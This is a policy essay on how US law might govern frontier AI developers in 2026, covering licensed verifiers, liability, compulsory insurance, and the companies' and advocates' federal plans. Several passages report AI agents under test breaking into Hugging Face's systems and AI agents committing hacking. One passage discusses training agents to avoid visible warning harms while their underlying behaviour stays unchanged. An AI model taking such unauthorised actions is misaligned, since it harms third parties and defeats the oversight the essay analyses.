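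After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors reworked the relevant parts of the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill and that Ball joined after leaving the White House, every large developer would need an outside auditor to certify that it was following its framework. Only a "very large" developer would also need an IVO to decide whether the framework, if followed properly, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, puts the threshold for very large developers at $5 billion in revenue.

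That second judgement is the July bill's main improvement on the state laws. The bill would let an IVO reject weak thresholds that an Illinois auditor will have to accept.

It is still not quite an outcome-based rule, because the IVO would assess a plan. Fathom praises the bill for holding everyone to a single public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", but "adequate" is a very broad word and someone has to decide what it means. The Commerce Department would set the criteria for licensing IVOs and would step in directly only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless those criteria specified a limit, private firms would largely make the decision that the Commons committee wants to reserve for government.

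The system would also need capable officials to supervise the IVOs. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing little to set up that office. This is a serious defect in a bill of this kind, because an IVO has little to fear from an office that lacks the staff to check its work.

The July version of the bill would have blocked new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. Trahan has since revised it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised version would not override stronger state laws and would let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Congress has not passed any version.

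| | Who defines the result | Must developers take part? | What a developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (2020) | Government | Yes | Permission to operate |
| Ball's private governance (2025) | Private bodies under government licence | No | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse |
| Connecticut pilot | The verifier proposes, the state agrees | No | Evidence to use in some private lawsuits |
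| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Congress requires an "adequate" framework, which the IVO interprets | Yes, if very large | Compliance with the law |

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

A developer that hires its own verifier can switch to another if it dislikes the findings. Clark and Hadfield include this freedom in their design because the threat of losing customers pushes private regulators to improve. The June draft also required developers to retain an IVO. Connecticut's act requires each IVO to have policies on independence and conflicts of interest but contains no rule on who pays, so developers presumably will.

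Letting developers choose their verifier can weaken a standard even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each verifier has an 80% chance of rejecting a reckless developer's model, and their mistakes are independent. The developer has a 20% chance of passing if it is assigned a single verifier, but about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) if it can try all five of the IVOs that Connecticut allows and needs only one certificate. Real verifiers would tend to make similar mistakes, which would lower the 67% figure, but a developer that knew which IVO was the most lenient would start there.

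Publishing every failed application would help a lot. Connecticut requires companies to take part in a way that is "transparent to the public". The department could read that as covering failures, though the act isn't explicit.

The best evidence on the conflict of interest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors then reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

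The study supports assigning and paying verifiers centrally, which a legislature could do for frontier AI by charging developers a fee. But the problem is much easier with pollution, because a second inspector could measure the same chimney again. If a second IVO disagreed with the first about whether a safety framework was adequate, that might just be a difference of opinion, and nobody could be sure which one had been too lenient.

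Central assignment would give verifiers less reason to invest in better methods, because they could not win customers by doing so. But with so few frontier developers, competition among verifiers was never likely to be strong, and giving it up for independence seems worthwhile. Another possible remedy is to require developers to buy insurance, so that the insurer loses money if a verifier is careless.

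### Legal protection as a reward

A voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and Ball offers a lot. If a hacker used a certified model to black out a city, the victims could not recover damages from the developer. They could sue the hacker, but he probably couldn't pay even if the police found him. The developer would also have less reason to take precautions that its verifier had not thought of, which matters when the technology changes faster than checklists are updated.

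Connecticut offers much less. If someone sues over an injury or property damage, the developer can show the court that an IVO verified the model against that specific risk, but the act doesn't require the court to conclude that the developer was careful. The developer can't use the verification if the Attorney General or a state agency brings the case, or if the developer acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a correction the IVO required.

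This is fairer to victims, but it may not attract many developers. To use invented figures, if a company expected to lose an average of $10 million a year in such lawsuits and verification cost $3 million a year, the certificate would have to cut its losses by 30% for the company to break even. A small software company might join anyway to reassure its customers. A well-known frontier developer has less need for a certificate from Connecticut, and one with something to hide has a strong reason to stay out.

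Compulsory verification avoids this bargain. If the law requires a developer to hire an IVO, as the July FRONTIER Act would for the largest companies, legislators do not need to give up victims' right to sue.

### The same reports for a different reader

IVOs would still need paperwork, although their supporters often present them as an alternative to it. To judge a model, a verifier would want the developer's test results, its list of incidents, an account of its safeguards and notice of any major change, which is roughly what the reporting laws already require. The June draft would have given IVOs access to company materials and required them to report their audits to the federal centre. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that people in the industry were already complaining about the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing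 requirements.

However, the reports would go to an IVO instead of California's emergency office, and that could matter more than the amount of paperwork. Unlike the office, an IVO could ask for the full results, run its own tests and refuse a certificate. It could also drop a question that was no longer useful without waiting for a legislature to amend the list. These powers would answer part of Fryer's objection that safe and reckless companies can file the same report, as long as the IVO actually refused to certify the reckless ones.

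Developers would save work only if legislators removed existing duties when they introduced the verifiers, and legislators have so far shown little sign of doing that. Connecticut's pilot does not exempt anyone from another state's reporting law. The July FRONTIER Act would have required a public safety framework, a report with each new model and notice of serious incidents, in addition to the auditor and the IVO.

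## Liability and insurance in place of reports

Even with licensed verifiers, somebody has to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Supporters of liability think the law can avoid that step. If developers had to pay for the harm their models cause, they argue, each company could work out which precautions were worth taking, and no official would need to approve a plan or read a report. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that liability "scales automatically with the risk" and leaves the choice of precautions to the companies, which are often best placed to find the cheap ones.

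### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. American courts mostly use negligence and keep strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting with explosives. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under negligence, a person injured by AI has to identify a well-established precaution that the developer skipped and prove that it would have prevented the harm. Identifying one is difficult because frontier AI has few well-established precautions.

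Economists expect a company that bears the full cost of harm to take about the right amount of care, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a model would cause an average of $100 million of harm a year if its developer did nothing, and the developer could take three precautions:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Check customers' identities | $10m | $40m |
| Monitor use for attacks | $20m | $30m |
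| Delay each release by six months | $50m | $20m |

Under strict liability, the developer would buy the first two precautions, because each saves more in damages than it costs, and reject the delay. It would spend $30 million on precautions and $30 million on damages. No other combination is cheaper for the company or for society, and the developer would choose this one without the government having to know any of these figures.

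A court that applied negligence perfectly would lead to the same precautions, although victims would bear the remaining $30 million. But the court would need to know which precautions existed and what they cost, which is most of what a regulator would need to know. Negligence also gives a developer little reason to invent a precaution that no competitor uses, since a court is unlikely to find the developer careless for lacking one.

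The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was negligent, that the AI was defective or that it acted without human control. The bill could therefore cover a blackout caused by a hacker who directed the AI step by step, which SB 53 probably does not. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also ban forced arbitration and void contracts that make someone else pay the damages a developer owes.

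Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that general legal principles are enough, and that heavier penalties for AI will deter people from using it and favour large organisations over start-ups. He is mainly worried about laws that penalise the use of AI, such as those in Colorado and New York City. His objection is weaker against a rule that applies only to catastrophic harm and a handful of very large developers.

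### A harm larger than the company

The economists' argument assumes the company can pay. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. The table below compares a developer of that size with one worth $20 billion. It assumes each harm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year, and that victims can collect up to the company's full value.

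| Size of the harm | Expected harm per year | Expected payment, $1.75 trillion developer | Expected payment, $20 billion developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| $100 billion | $100m | $100m | $20m |
| $10 trillion | $10bn | $1.75bn | $20m |

For a $10 trillion harm, such as a very bad engineered pandemic, the expected harm exceeds the larger developer's expected payment by $8.25 billion a year. If a safeguard costing $3 billion a year would eliminate the risk, society should want the developer to buy it, but the developer would save at most $1.75 billion a year in damages.

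The true gap is probably much wider, because a company's market value mostly reflects the profits investors expect, which would shrink quickly if its model killed many people. If victims could collect only $200 billion, the expected payment would fall to $200 million, or 2% of the expected harm.

The smaller developer's incentives fail at a much lower level of harm. It faces the same expected payment for a $100 billion harm as for a $10 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to stop a bad accident from becoming a hundred times worse. The larger company could probably pay for a serious regional blackout. Liability could therefore work fairly well for many accidents that legislators call catastrophic, if a large company causes them.

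### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil starts from the problem in the table, that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. He thinks courts could make developers pay for that risk before a catastrophe happens, and proposes punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases where the developer can still pay. *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, describes these cases as "nearly catastrophic" disasters.

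Suppose the fault that creates the larger developer's 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster also creates a 1 in 10 chance of a small accident. To make the developer face the missing $8.25 billion, a court would charge it $82.5 billion (8.25 ÷ 0.1) in punitive damages if the small accident happened. The developer could pay that, and would now be willing to buy the $3 billion safeguard to avoid the risk.

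The smaller developer would owe about $100 billion, five times what it is worth, so the repair fails for the companies that need it most. It also fails for any company if warnings are rare. If the small accident were no more likely than the disaster, the court would have to charge the larger developer $8.25 trillion. Weil, writing for LawAI, accepts that liability does not work well for risks unlikely to produce warning shots.

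A developer might also learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without preventing the disaster, for example by training its agents never to touch other companies' networks during tests while leaving their underlying behaviour unchanged. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, Weil agrees that this is a problem. He would tie punitive damages closely to how far reducing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That is sensible, but a court would have to estimate this effect as well as the chance of catastrophe, and nobody knows either number.

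American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, an $82.5 billion award would be 8,250 times the compensation. Publishing the formula in a statute beforehand might help, because the Court has been partly concerned with whether companies had fair notice, but judges would probably still not uphold such a large award.

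### Making developers buy insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the smaller developer's problem more directly. Before training or releasing a powerful model, a company would have to buy enough cover to pay for a large accident. Weil's scheme includes this requirement, and according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the cover he would require grows with a model's potentially dangerous abilities.

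Suppose the law required the $20 billion developer to carry $100 billion of insurance. If the chance of a $100 billion accident were 1 in 1,000 each year, a fair premium would be about $100 million a year, plus the insurer's costs and profit. A safeguard that halved the chance would cut the premium by about $50 million, giving the developer a reason to spend up to that much on it. Without insurance, the same safeguard would save the developer only $10 million in expected damages.

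LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* presents compulsory insurance as a better alternative to licensed verifiers, which developers would typically choose and pay. A developer would pay its insurer too, and might shop around for a cheap one, but unlike a verifier, an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own capital. One insurer covering several developers would also have a reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. Another LawAI article compares this to fire insurance, where a company that insures a whole street takes into account how a fire-resistant house benefits the neighbours, which the homeowner ignores.

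This approach depends on the insurer being able to pay. An insurer with $20 billion of capital that sells $100 billion of cover has the same distorted incentives as the developer. It could also underprice the risk of a rare disaster for years, reporting good profits and looking competent until the disaster happened. Regulators would need to require enough capital, which they could do only with their own estimate of the risk.

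### What insurers were selling in 2026

Most insurers were moving away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which insurers can add to general liability policies, took effect on 1 January. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an allegation alone. In July, the organisation that writes standard policy wording confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

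Insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to apply it. According to an October 2025 analysis that CSIS reproduces, ordinary liability policies still covered injury and physical damage from AI defects.

A few specialists were selling new cover:

- Munich Re pays out when a particular AI system performs worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate.
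- Armilla AI covers failures such as underperformance and false output, up to $25 million per customer.
- The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million per customer.
- CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

These products are mainly for businesses that use AI. The best available figure for developers is OpenAI's reported cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is less than a third of SB 53's $1 billion property damage threshold for a catastrophic event, and 0.003% of a $10 trillion harm. An insurer with $300 million at stake has a reason to prevent accidents, but no reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $10 trillion.

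Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because they lack data on losses. CSIS lists AI failures that cost from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. A survey of the Lloyd's insurance market found that members' responses mostly rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Insurers also fear that a single fault in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. They can normally absorb a large claim because most of their other customers don't make one that year, but that doesn't work if all the customers use the same model.

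The record of cyber insurance is discouraging too. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to make their customers more secure. Those insurers had their own capital at risk, which is the feature LawAI relies on. LawAI's supporters could reply that a compulsory policy with a very high limit would make an insurer take the risk more seriously, but the insurer would still need some way to inspect the developer.

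### Who could cover the largest losses

Other proposals would raise money outside the insurance industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but they would lose their money if a defined AI disaster happened. The fund would hold the cash from the start, so the payout would not depend on a company being solvent after the disaster. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) discusses making rival developers share a liability that one of them cannot pay. This would give each company a reason to watch the others, but it could also punish a careful company for a reckless competitor's accident.

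Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover developers' liability, as it has partly done for nuclear accidents in the United States since 1957. Developers above a computing threshold would have to join the scheme and pay fees that reflected their risk. A government can cover far larger losses than any insurer but, like an insurer, it would have to price the risk without loss data. Trout also points out that governments are no more able than companies to pay for an existential catastrophe. No fund can pay compensation if nobody is left to receive it, so for that risk the fees matter only for how they affect developers' behaviour beforehand.

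Liability also misses some harm that a developer causes indirectly. As Weil notes in his LawAI article, a company that advances the technology may lead its rivals to hurry and take less care, and no court could sensibly hold it liable for the rivals' accidents.

### Fryer's menu

Fryer wants to use the developer's private knowledge of its own risk. He would replace identical reports, which safe and reckless companies can both file, with a menu of obligations designed so that each company's choice reveals its risk.

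Here is an invented example with two developers. Each year, the careful one has a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion, and the reckless one has a 10% chance. The regulator does not know which is which, and offers both of them the same two options:

- **Full liability:** no inspections, but the company pays the whole $1 billion if an accident happens.
- **Supervision:** inspections and controls that cost the company $50 million a year, but it pays only $200 million if an accident happens.

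| | Expected yearly cost of full liability | Expected yearly cost of supervision | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | $10m | $52m | Full liability |
| Reckless developer | $100m | $70m | Supervision |

Each company picks the cheaper option, so the regulator learns where to send its inspectors without asking companies to describe their risks. Any company with a yearly accident risk above 6.25% would choose supervision. If a supervised company had an accident, someone else, possibly a public fund, would have to cover the other $800 million.

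The menu stops working if the reckless company is too poor to pay full damages. With only $400 million in assets, it would expect to pay $40 million a year under full liability, so it would choose that option and be mistaken for a careful company. Legislators could prevent this by requiring proof of funds or insurance from anyone who chose full liability, but that brings back the problem of finding an insurer.

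The menu also fails if developers don't know their own risk, because their choices reflect only what they believe, and their beliefs about disasters that have never happened could be far from the truth. A developer that sincerely but wrongly put its chance of an accident at 1% would choose full liability and avoid inspection. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI, where the most dangerous company may well be an overconfident one.

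### The SAFE AI Act draft and other bills

Liability gained support in Washington in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside systems. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflicts over who pays. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

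The most ambitious proposal is the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that description well. A blackout that a hacker told a model to cause is much less clearly covered, since the model would be doing what its user intended.

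The draft combines liability with reporting requirements. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release. Hashim and colleagues see the bill's timing as the biggest problem, because most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

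An Illinois bill from February 2026 proposed nearly the opposite bargain. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. Those harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A careless developer could therefore publish its documents and owe the victims nothing, which should seem a very bad trade to anyone who thinks that reports are mostly paperwork.

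### Proving that the model caused the harm

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim must still prove causation. Suppose that hackers of a certain skill have a 4% chance of blacking out a city on their own and a 7% chance with a model's help. Of every seven blackouts by hackers using the model, four would have happened anyway, so the chance that the model caused any particular one is about 43%. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so all seven victims would lose, including the three whose blackouts the model did cause.

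If the model raised the chance to 10%, the figure would be 60% and every victim could win. The developer would then pay for every blackout, including the four in ten that would have happened without the model. Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the probability, as some have done in other kinds of cases. They would need good estimates of how much the model helps an attacker, and the obvious source for those is the developer's own testing.

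Causation is easier to prove when a model acts alone, as long as the victim knows whose model it was. According to CSIS, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might never have known whom to sue. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done, and for $100 million worth of computing power to defend the wider community. OpenAI had agreed to neither request when CSIS wrote its account.

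### Courts and insurers need records

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its documents, but only those it wrote and kept. SB 53 makes developers keep their unredacted documents for five years. The Future of Life Institute's bill would give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury, so a victim who sued late might find that the most useful record was gone.

Published frameworks can also help a court decide what counts as careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just what is common, which could give legal weight to voluntary standards such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework. If three developers describe a safeguard in their frameworks, a fourth that lacks it will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to have one. But negligence liability also gives companies a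 reason to avoid writing down dangers they know about. Strict liability weakens that reason, because the company pays whether or not it knew of the danger.

Insurers need different records, mainly of how often things go wrong and what they cost. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents and says its other insurance proposals depend on it. Schwarcz and Wolff similarly want regulators to make companies supply standardised incident data rather than wait for insurers to collect it. California's incident reports would be of little use to insurers because they leave out most accidents that hurt nobody, which are probably the only ones frequent enough to base prices on.

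Economic theory also favours combining testing with liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer whose algorithm might harm other people in ways that are hard to predict. They find that compulsory testing alone does not produce the best result, but that adding liability comes close to it if the tests are cheap, even when the developer cannot pay for all the harm. The model assumes that tests can reveal the harm, which is still disputed for frontier AI.

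## Keeping the reports and adding standards, audits and a power to act

Many people who want stronger rules for frontier AI would keep the reporting duties and build on them. Regulators can hardly enforce a safety standard without records of what a developer tested and found, and a report achieves little if nobody can act on it. In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the largest developers, accepted at least part of this argument when each published a plan for federal law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published a stricter plan in August. In December, Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.

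The four plans agree that developers should publish a safety framework, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. They disagree about who should decide whether a developer is safe enough and what should happen if it isn't. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They wanted the government to set those standards because they did not trust the companies to write their own rules.

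### The companies' plans

A year after proposing a law focused mostly on disclosure, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its *Advanced AI Framework* that "transparency alone is not sufficient". Under its new plan, developers would have to produce a safety framework, a system card for each significant new model, regular risk reports on all their models, and incident reports within 15 days. The plan would cover models trained with at least a tenth of the computation that California's law requires, if the developer earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

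Some of the details would close gaps in the state laws. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. It would have to publish a new system card if it released a model with weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability, even if it didn't consider the change substantial. Under a useful test for redactions, somebody who reads the public risk report should reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as somebody who has seen everything.

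Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, test the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it agreed with the company's assessment of the risk.

Anthropic thinks there should be some way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offers legislators a set of options instead of one design. In the main option, a government agency could act if it found any of four violations:

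- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards on.

The agency could then seek fines, stop the company from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. The first three violations concern the process and should be fairly easy to establish. Only the fourth concerns the result, and there is a lot of room to disagree about what counts as "significant".

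OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is weaker on this point. OpenAI proposes a yearly audit by an independent firm to check that a developer is following the law and its own framework. It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The developer would make the final decision, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

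The plan does put some indirect pressure on developers, since federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation. As worded, though, it might let a developer keep its government customers even if its system did badly in the evaluation.

OpenAI's plan also limits incident reports to "deployed models". The month after OpenAI published the plan, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by agents OpenAI had been testing. Unless "deployed" covers models under test, a developer would not have to report a similar break-in.

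Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) would give most of the regulatory work to a new private body, the frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). A federal agency would supervise the FARO and could overrule it. The design is modeled partly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices stockbrokers, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes binding rules for the power grid. Developers would fund the FARO, which would let it pay market salaries. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives.

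Google first wants yearly procedural audits, which check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. Substantive audits, which check the developer's models against technical standards that the FARO has adopted, would begin once suitable standards exist. Before releasing a materially new model, the developer would also have to attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework.

These audit terms favour developers. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, which would make it hard to follow up a suspicion. The developer could respond to the findings and plan its corrections before the auditor finalised the report. Only the FARO would receive the final version. In Illinois, by contrast, developers will have to publish their audit reports, although with redactions.

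### Standards set by government

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every developer's framework and update them on a fixed cycle. The regulator would draw on developers' current practices, technical analysis by CAISI and independent research. Developers could contribute evidence but would not write the standards. If one company showed that it could reliably stop its model from attacking power companies, the regulator could require equally strong protection from its competitors in the next cycle.

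Each cycle could raise the level of safety but not lower it. This would prevent developers from quietly weakening their commitments when a competitor got ahead. It could also lock in a required test that turned out to be useless, so ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement as long as the public was no less safe.

ARI distinguishes two kinds of checking, which roughly match Google's two kinds of audit. Compliance assurance checks whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Government examiners would do both from the start. They would test the models directly, and a standing team would inspect each company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks.

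Private verifiers might eventually do much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy. In the final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each area of risk and the government would assign another, making it harder for developers to get by with a lenient verifier. Suppose, as before, that each honest verifier has an 80% chance of rejecting a reckless developer's model. Even if the developer chose a verifier that approved everything, it would have only a 20% chance of getting past the one the government assigned. Developers' fees would also go through a government-run fund, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer.

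Under ARI's plan, developers would publish their frameworks, system cards and risk reports. They would also send the government confidential quarterly filings on how far AI was automating their own research, and report any major change within four business days. The filings would be based on figures an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power that AI systems use for autonomous research and the share of those systems' work that a human reviews.

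In an emergency, certain senior officials could immediately halt the development, internal use or release of a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Approval before release

Under ARI's plan, a developer could release a model unless somebody stopped it. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act, by contrast, as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model and private verification organisations would test it. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had already called for a law requiring every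 AI company to accept independent monitors.

Other proposals in Congress fall between a reporting law and a licence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the July version of the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency power. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care, create a power to block unsafe models and override state AI laws. The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest in one respect, since according to Hashim and colleagues it would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improved, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

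| | What the developer reports | Who checks | What counts as failure | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework, system cards, risk reports, incidents | An independent evaluator; perhaps a government agency later | Missing reports, a poor evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency or a court, if legislators choose that option |
| OpenAI | Framework, release reports, incidents, progress in automating AI research | A yearly auditor, CAISI before release, and certified assessors | Breaking the reporting and safety duties | Only the developer |
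| Google | Framework, model documents, incidents, a statement of compliance before release | Independent auditors, who report to the FARO | Breaking its own framework; later, missing the FARO's standards | Not settled, though the FARO could enforce binding rules |
| ARI | Framework, system cards, risk reports, incidents, confidential filings on automated research | Government examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Breaking its own framework, or having one below the federal minimum | The government, with court review |
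| MONITOR Act | Submits advanced models for approval | Private verification organisations | Not getting approval | The government, by withholding approval |

The proposals would also affect state laws differently. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own plan. ARI would let states go further than the federal minimum, and the MONITOR Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

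### How specific should each duty be?

These plans combine precise duties, such as reporting an incident within 15 days, with broad ones, such as keeping catastrophic risk below a "significant" level. Schuett and colleagues offer a method for deciding which duties should be precise. They consider each duty separately, because a single law can sensibly contain both kinds.

They start with four questions about how specific a duty should be at most:

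1. How well do people understand the risk?
2. Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
3. How important is legal certainty?
4. Do the companies' interests match the public's?

If a risk is poorly understood, or it is unclear what would reduce it, that is a reason to keep the duty broad. A strong need for certainty is usually a reason to make it precise. If companies' interests conflict with the public's, the law should either prescribe their behaviour or have someone closely monitor how they interpret a broad duty.

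Four more questions help to decide whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should fill in the details. The questions are who has the expertise and information, who can update the requirement quickly enough, whose interests match the public's, and whether a higher authority can supervise whoever gets the job. A legislature might therefore require "adequate" testing, leave a regulator to define that term, and let a standards body write the protocol.

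Schuett and colleagues applied the method to nine safety practices in 2024 and concluded that most of the duties should stay broad for now. They recommend that the law begin with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, while regulators closely watch how companies comply. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators might also work permanently in the developers' offices. As regulators learned which measures worked, they could turn the principles into rules.

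American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, starting with detailed rules and shifting towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that the government initially knew more than industry about nuclear power, because the military had developed the technology. The government has no such advantage with frontier AI.

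Google's plan also moves from general commitments to technical standards, but it leaves out an important part of the first stage. Schuett and colleagues would have regulators enforce a binding principle before the standards existed, so an official could reject a framework that left the risk too high. Under Google's plan, procedural auditors could object only if a company broke its own framework.

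### Model reporting as a worked case

Schuett and colleagues prefer broad duties, with reporting as the main exception. They think reporting requirements should probably be "quite specific", because it is already fairly clear what information governments need, and developers commonly publish documents such as model cards. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information, so they would probably answer a vague request vaguely.

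They think regulators can write these requirements themselves, because regulators often collect information from companies and are less likely than standards bodies to give in to industry pressure. By that reasoning, New York was wiser than California because it let an office add reporting requirements.

For a model that might help someone attack a power company, the details could work like this (the wording is invented):

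- **The legislature** requires developers to report how they tested the model's hacking ability and what they found.
- **The regulator** requires them to state, for each test, the number of attempts, the success rate, whether the safeguards were on, and how much access outside evaluators had.
- **A standards body** defines what counts as one attempt.

These rules would not tell developers which tests to run. Schuett and colleagues would leave that choice to developers for now, partly because a developer usually knows best how to bring out its own model's abilities. The law could still be strict about how companies describe their tests, so that readers could at least see how two companies' tests differed.

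The same approach does not work for the part of a report that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. There is no agreed way to calculate that risk, so developers required to enter a number on a form would mostly invent one. A broad duty to explain their reasoning makes more sense there, so one report may need both precise and broad requirements.

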